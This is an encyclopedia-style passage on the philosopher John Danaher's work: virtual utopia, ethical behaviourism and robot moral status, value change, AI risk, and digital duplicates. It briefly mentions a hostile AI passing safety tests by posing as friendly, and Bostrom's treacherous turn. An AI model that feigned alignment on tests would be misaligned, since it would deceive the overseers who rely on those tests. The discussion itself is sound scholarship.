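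He drew on Bernard Suits, a philosopher who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The easiest way to get a golf ball into a hole would be to carry it there, but the rules forbid that, and players accept the rules because they make the game possible. This protects games from automation in a way that medicine is not protected, since researchers no longer need to look for a cure once a machine has found it. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for years, but people still play, because having a computer choose their moves would defeat the purpose. Players can develop skills, make friends and achieve things, even if nothing outside the game depends on who wins.

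Danaher also used an idea from the political philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that no single society could be ideal for everyone and imagined a framework in which people could freely found, join and leave communities. This would be hard to arrange on land, where communities need territory, but virtual worlds could make it much easier.

By Danaher's own standard, however, people in the virtual utopia would lose a good deal. Winning at golf doesn't help the sick or add much to knowledge, so most of their worthwhile activity would have to come from skill, beauty and friendship. The argument is also in tension with his 2014 paper on hyperagency, in which he denied that great work gets its meaning mainly from its difficulty. In a game, people create the difficulty on purpose. He could reply that games are only the best option left once machines have taken over the great work.

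Some readers objected that everyone in this utopia would have "first world problems". Danaher told Byford there was some truth in this, because the book assumes technological abundance. He denied that life would stagnate, since people who didn't have to worry about basic needs would be free to explore. That answers the fear of boredom, but not the worry that only rich countries would reach this utopia. Byford also thought the book avoided economics. Danaher agreed that people without jobs would need a share of the income that machines produce, but he had chosen to write about meaning and took no position on how to share the money. He was also cautious about his main conclusion, and said only that the virtual utopia was better than most people would expect.

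### Ethical behaviourism

If machines become more capable, people may also have to decide whether they owe them anything. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face and fairly limited conversation. Critics called it a stunt, and one joked about putting a dress on her smartphone and asking for the same press coverage. They assumed that looking and acting like a person could not be enough for moral status. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), argued that it could be, if the performance were good enough. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

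1. If a robot behaves in roughly the same way as a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, they should give the robot that status too.
2. Robots can behave in roughly the same way as such beings.
3. Therefore, it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

Danaher called the theory behind the first premise ethical behaviourism. He announced the paper in a 2019 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, where he described the paper as his first extended defence of the theory and said the idea was not original to him.

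The theory is about what counts as evidence of moral status. Danaher allowed that a being might have moral status because it is sentient, or able to feel things such as pain. But nobody can observe another being's pain directly. We infer a dog's pain from its yelping and pulling away, and Danaher thought consistency required us to infer the same about a robot that behaved that way. He counted brain activity as behaviour too, since scientists can record it.

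Danaher imagined a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. If you see him running and jumping the next day, you can conclude from this further behaviour that he was pretending. A robot would also have to behave consistently, so a single yelp would not be enough, but it would not need to sweat, fidget or look human.

How a robot would have to behave to have moral status depends on which being it is compared with. Few robots behave like a competent adult, but many people think that chickens and mice have some moral status. Danaher argued for a low threshold because it is worse to exclude a being that deserves moral concern than to include one that doesn't. He also argued that robots might soon cross that threshold. People might then need a good reason to damage such a robot, erase its memories or switch it off, and manufacturers might have a duty to give it the best life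 they could. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson proposed not building such robots, but Danaher doubted that any rule could stop people from building them.

Michael Hauskeller had already objected in *Robot Sex* that if we know engineers programmed a robot to act lovingly, we have no reason to think it feels any love. Danaher replied that being designed can't rule out moral status, since a genetically engineered baby would have the same status as any other child.

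Jilles Smids, a philosopher in the Netherlands, thought that this reply missed the point. In *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), he argued that we infer pain because it is the best explanation of what we see, and that a robot's behaviour may have a better one. Pain explains a real dog's yelp well, because the dog has nerves and a brain somewhat like ours, but a robot dog most likely yelps because its makers built it to imitate a dog. Smids did not claim that a designed being could never have moral status. He concluded that we should consider how a robot was made and what it is made of, as well as how it behaves.

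If the makers programmed the robot dog to yelp whether or not it feels anything, we cannot tell from its yelp whether it is in pain. Danaher had met the same problem in 2015 with safety tests that a hostile AI could pass as easily as a friendly one.

Danaher responded to Smids in *What Matters for Moral Status* (2021), a paper mainly about another critic, Henry Shevlin. Shevlin wanted to compare robots with humans and animals by their cognitive capacities, such as memory and problem-solving, and not by behaviour alone. He imagined a sea slug that reacts to injury like a more complex animal, but through simple mechanisms in its skin. Most people would doubt that the slug feels pain. Danaher thought these doubts might be unjustified, because some people with congenital hydrocephalus behave fairly normally despite lacking brain structures that most humans have, and nobody should question their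 moral status.

Danaher's main reply was that cognitive evidence itself depends on behaviour. Scientists learned what parts of the brain do by observing, for example, that people with damage to a certain region could not form new memories. Shevlin also worried that engineers could build an AI to pass a behavioural test and do little else. Danaher granted this, but pointed out that people can cheat other tests too. He knew from his early work on lie detection that they can defeat even brain-scan tests by controlling their attention.

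Danaher had claimed that ethical behaviourism could stay neutral about what gives a being moral status. Smids pointed out that we must already think sentience matters before we can treat yelping as relevant. Danaher conceded this point, saying that the theory was only relatively neutral and would work as long as moral status depended on some mental property. He also accepted that people can use other kinds of evidence, but maintained that behaviour is more reliable. He presented these changes as a clarification, but *Criticizing Danaher’s Approach to Superficial State Deception* (2023) treats the result as a significantly revised theory.

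His reply to Shevlin is more convincing about brains than about robots. Scientists had to work out what a brain does by watching how people behave, but an engineer who programmed a robot to yelp when someone hits it already knows why it yelps. If the robot learned to yelp by itself, the reason is harder to identify, though imitation might still be the best explanation if it learned by copying real dogs.

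## Changing morals, digital duplicates and present standing, 2021 to 2026

From 2021 Danaher published a series of papers on how technology changes what people value. People who write about the ethics of AI usually start from values they already hold, such as privacy or equality, and ask whether a technology is consistent with them, as Danaher had often done himself. He told Pondering AI that one motive for the change was "slightly cynical", since academics stand out by asking questions that others aren't.

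In his interview with Vilaça and Karasinski, Danaher argued that values change, even within a family. His parents grew up in an Ireland where the Catholic Church largely set social morality, and his own values already differed from theirs. He saw no reason to think that people today had arrived at the final set. European policymakers, he said, nonetheless treat dignity, freedom and equality as fixed and try to keep technology from damaging them.

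### Axiological futurism

Danaher called this field axiological futurism, the systematic study of how human values could or should change in the future. (Axiology is the theory of what is good and bad.) He argued for it in *Axiological Futurism*, a paper in the journal *Futures*. In a 2021 blog post of the same name announcing the paper, he said that four journals had rejected it and that he still considered it one of his more important pieces.

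The aim was to plan for different scenarios, not to make exact predictions. On Danaher's account, a society's values can change in three ways. The society can widen or narrow the circle of beings whose interests count. Many societies widened it when they abolished slavery. It can also add to its list of good and bad things or take something off, as when people stopped thinking of sex before marriage as bad. Or it can rank the same things differently. That leaves far too many possibilities to describe, since there are more than 3.6 million ways to rank just ten goods.

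Danaher began by adapting a theory from the historian Ian Morris, who argues that a society's values depend on how it gets its energy. Foragers have little control over their food supply, so they share what they find and tend to be fairly equal. Farming societies relied on hard manual labour, often by slaves, and came to see inequality as right. Societies that burn fossil fuels are more equal politically and much less tolerant of violence. Danaher thought that intelligence might matter more than energy, because people have to solve problems to get energy.

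He described three types of society, each led by a different kind of intelligence. A society led by individual intelligence values freedom, self-reliance and personal responsibility, and favours technologies that make individuals more capable. One led by collective intelligence puts the group first, values solidarity and common ownership, and depends on technologies that help people communicate. In one led by artificial intelligence, machines do the important thinking and people enjoy leisure, games and abundance, much as in the virtual utopia of his 2019 book. Real societies mix all three, so he drew a triangle with one type at each corner.

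In the interview, Danaher placed the European Union nearer the individual corner and China nearer the AI corner, because China used facial recognition and credit scoring to control its population. He admitted that this was very simplistic. It also seems to expose a problem with the triangle, because the AI corner is supposed to stand for leisure and abundance. A government that uses cameras to keep order promotes neither, and might belong nearer the collective corner. The triangle leaves out who controls AI, which probably has a large effect on how AI changes a society's values.

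Danaher said he was "not convinced" that the model was correct, only that it was worth exploring. The paper had called it too simple. He cared more about getting people to study future values at all, and the philosophers who responded mostly discussed how to do that. In *Future value change* (2022), Hopster noted that the field had no clear way to separate realistic possibilities from far-fetched ones. In *Two notes on Axiological Futurism* (2023), Lundgren wanted the field to concentrate on disagreements and on comparing systems of value. By April 2026, the Scopus database listed 37 citations of *Axiological futurism*.

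Jeroen Hopster, then at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, also wrote *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions* (2022) with Danaher. In one example, they compare the Irish and US constitutions. Irish voters can amend theirs by a simple majority and have done so many times. The US Constitution is much harder to amend, and its most recent amendment, a minor one about the pay of members of Congress, was proposed some 200 years before it was ratified. Danaher argued that Ireland's institutions leave more room for values to change, whatever technology people use.

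Danaher and Hopster also argued that one can study future values without being a moral relativist. Even if moral truths never change, people's understanding of them does.

### Six mechanisms of moral change

Danaher's most practical work on the subject was with Henrik Skaug Sætra, then at Østfold University College in Norway. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, identified six ways in which technology changes people's moral beliefs and habits. The smartphone does all six:

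1. It changes people's options. Someone at a concert can film it and post the video, and has to decide whether to do so or just listen.
2. It changes what choices cost. Insulting a stranger online carries little risk, so people do it more readily. For a girl in a strict religious community, breaking the rules has become riskier, because anyone who sees her may have a camera.
3. It makes new relationships possible, both with people far away and perhaps with machines.
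4. It changes what people expect of each other. Nobody with only a landline had to explain why they had missed a call while they were out. Now an employer may expect an answer at night, and some countries have passed laws against that.
5. It shifts power. Citizens can record police brutality, and governments can watch citizens.
6. It changes how people see things. They may come to see an ordinary day as material to share or make money from.

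On Pondering AI, Danaher said that changes in options and costs were the most important, because the other changes largely follow from them.

The effects can also spread from one part of morality to another. According to figures that Danaher and Sætra cite, effective contraception cut the risk of an unwanted pregnancy from over 85 per cent a year to less than 5 per cent. Sex outside marriage became less risky and, in time, less shameful. Some of the people who then had sex outside marriage didn't use contraception, or it failed. As more of them had children outside marriage, the stigma of doing so faded too.

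It is hard to know how much of this was due to the technology. Danaher pointed out in the 2022 interview that Ireland had once banned the sale of contraceptives, so the law had to change before the pill could make much difference there. He thought technology, law and social attitudes had all contributed. He could see no technology behind the growing acceptance of same-sex marriage.

A published reply, *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, adds that new technologies often affect morality through new concepts. Mechanical ventilators, for example, let doctors keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, which raised the question of whether they could take its organs for transplant. The moral consequences became clear only as people worked out the concept of brain death.

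Danaher hoped that designers would go through the six mechanisms before releasing a product. The sociologist David Collingridge had described the difficulty with this in the early 1980s. While a technology is new, people can still control it but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is much harder to control. Danaher's example was phones in schools. Governments could easily have set rules in 2007, when the iPhone came out, but few people saw the need. By 2024 the Irish education minister wanted a ban, but by then parents relied on the phones too. Danaher, Hopster and five others discussed a similar problem in a 2024 paper on editing genes that children would inherit. The list of mechanisms helps only up to a point, because designers can use it to see where to look for moral change but not to work out how large the change will be.

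### Tragic choices and AI risk

In 2016, Danaher worried that robots would cause harm for which nobody deserved punishment. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argued that it can be good if nobody is to blame.

A tragic choice is one in which every option wrongs someone or sacrifices something important. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it, and there are equally strong reasons to save each of them. Danaher distinguished three ways of coping with such choices. The doctor can persuade herself that the choice wasn't really tragic, make the choice and live with the guilt, or hand it to somebody else, who then has to bear the guilt. If she hands it to a machine, nobody has to bear it. Danaher thought this could be an advantage of autonomous machines, but only if people accept the gap in responsibility and don't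 look for a person to blame.

The argument works best when the reasons are balanced. In practice, somebody has to tell the machine which factors to count, such as age or the chance of recovery, and that person may have made the tragic choice in advance. The argument also needs to fit with his 2016 paper on algocracy, in which he argued that people should be able to understand and challenge the decisions that bind them. The family of the patient who died would still deserve an explanation, even if nobody was to blame.

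In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Sætra and Danaher addressed a dispute between researchers who concentrate on harms that AI already does, such as discrimination, and those who concentrate on dangers from much more powerful systems, including human extinction. Each side has accused the other of drawing attention away from the real problem. Sætra and Danaher argued that both kinds of risk deserve attention, and that people should judge how serious a risk is separately from the politics of who gains by talking about it. They feared that otherwise nobody would manage either kind properly. Danaher had taken a less firm position in 2015, when he set out the debate over Bostrom's treacherous turn and declined to choose a side.

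### Digital duplicates

Digital duplicates are AI systems built to imitate particular people. Danaher became interested in them after a German magazine ran an "interview" in which AI had made up the answers of the racing driver Michael Schumacher, who has not spoken publicly since a skiing accident. In a more serious experiment, the philosopher Daniel Dennett let Anna Strasser and her colleagues train a language model on his writings. Experts on his work had some trouble telling its answers from his.

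Danaher could also imagine his own university replacing him with a digital duplicate, which might answer students' emails more quickly. Some universities had already continued to use recorded lectures after the lecturers died.

In *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), Danaher and Nyholm proposed a rule that they hoped most people could accept, whatever their moral theory. They called it the minimally viable permissibility principle. It permits someone to create and use a duplicate if five conditions hold:

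1. The person it imitates has given informed consent, both to its creation and to its continuing use.
2. It does at least some good.
3. People who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
4. Someone has taken appropriate steps to limit the risks.
5. The situation doesn't call for the real person.

Meeting all five is enough to make a duplicate permissible, but Danaher and Nyholm allowed for exceptions. The long dead can't consent, for instance, so the two philosophers suggested a waiting period of perhaps 70 years after death, like that in copyright law.

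Suppose a university wants a duplicate of a law lecturer to tutor students at night. She would have to know what it was for, be able to try it before the students did, and be free to withdraw her consent later. If she agreed only because she feared for her job, her consent would be doubtful. The duplicate would do some good if it helped a student who was stuck. The university could easily label it as a duplicate. Explaining a point of contract law probably doesn't require the lecturer herself, but a conversation with a student who is thinking of dropping out might.

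The risks are the hardest part. Danaher and Nyholm compared duplicates to digital music, which people copied so easily that piracy became almost impossible to stop. Someone could copy the lecturer's duplicate and use it to impersonate her, or the university could keep running it after she left. The project would not be permissible under the principle unless the university could prevent such misuse.

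They judged that Dennett's duplicate met the conditions, because he had agreed to it and the researchers had used it openly and carefully. But they added that a duplicate can be permissible and still be a bad idea. Dennett later had doubts about the technology. Danaher was blunter on Pondering AI, saying of such duplicates, "I don't think anyone should consent to it." If everyone took his advice, the principle would permit hardly any duplicates of living people. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *digital twins demand a new social contract*, proposes backing the conditions with enforceable legal rights, which might at least give the lecturer a way to get her duplicate switched off.

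In their other paper that year, *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024), Danaher and Nyholm asked whether duplicates would make people less valuable by making them less scarce. They distinguished instrumental scarcity from intrinsic scarcity. The lecturer is instrumentally scarce because she can teach only so many students. A duplicate could reduce that scarcity, which might help her reach more students or weaken her bargaining power, depending on the circumstances. She is also intrinsically scarce, because there is only one of her. A duplicate wouldn't change that, and they thought it might even make the real person seem rarer.

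Lundgren replied in *There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024) that nothing supported the claim that duplicates make people less valuable. Nyholm answered him and other critics in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity* (2024). Lange extended the idea to groups, which can also struggle to keep up their numbers and stay together.

### AI as an inventor

Duplicates also raise the question of who deserves credit for what an AI produces. In 2023 Danaher, Nyholm and a dozen others argued that generative AI creates an asymmetry between credit and blame. Someone who publishes a chatbot's false claim is to blame for not checking it, but they would deserve little praise for publishing a brilliant essay it wrote, because they did little of the work.

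Patent law has a similar problem, because an application must name an inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. Courts in several countries ruled against him, including the UK Supreme Court, which held in 2023 that an inventor must be a person. Danaher and Anıl Sena Bayındır, one of his doctoral students, argued the opposite in *Why We Should Recognise AI as an Inventor* (2025), published in the *Journal of Bioethical Inquiry*.

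An AI could be recognised as an inventor without owning anything. Companies already own many patents on which their employees are the named inventors. Supporters often argue that recognition would be more honest, since a company that can't name its AI has a reason to name a person who did much less. Opponents often argue that patents exist to encourage inventors and a machine needs no encouragement, but the people who pay for the machine may need some, which weakens the objection.

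### The planned book and present post

In the 2022 interview, Danaher said that he had a contract with MIT Press for a book on how values change. The book does not seem to have appeared by April 2026. The University of Galway's list of his publications in March 2025 did not include it, and neither did his university profile a year later. In 2024 he told Pondering AI that he was spending most of his time on the history of technology and moral change, from the beginnings of agriculture onwards.

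In April 2026 the University of Galway's profile of Danaher listed him as a Senior Lecturer and Associate Professor in the School of Law. He teaches contract law, applied legal theory and a course called Critical Thinking for Lawyers, and supervises students' research essays. Besides Bayındır, he has supervised the doctoral student Louisa Celine Klatt since 2024. The profile lists no prizes. According to the profile, he still runs his blog and podcast and writes for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.
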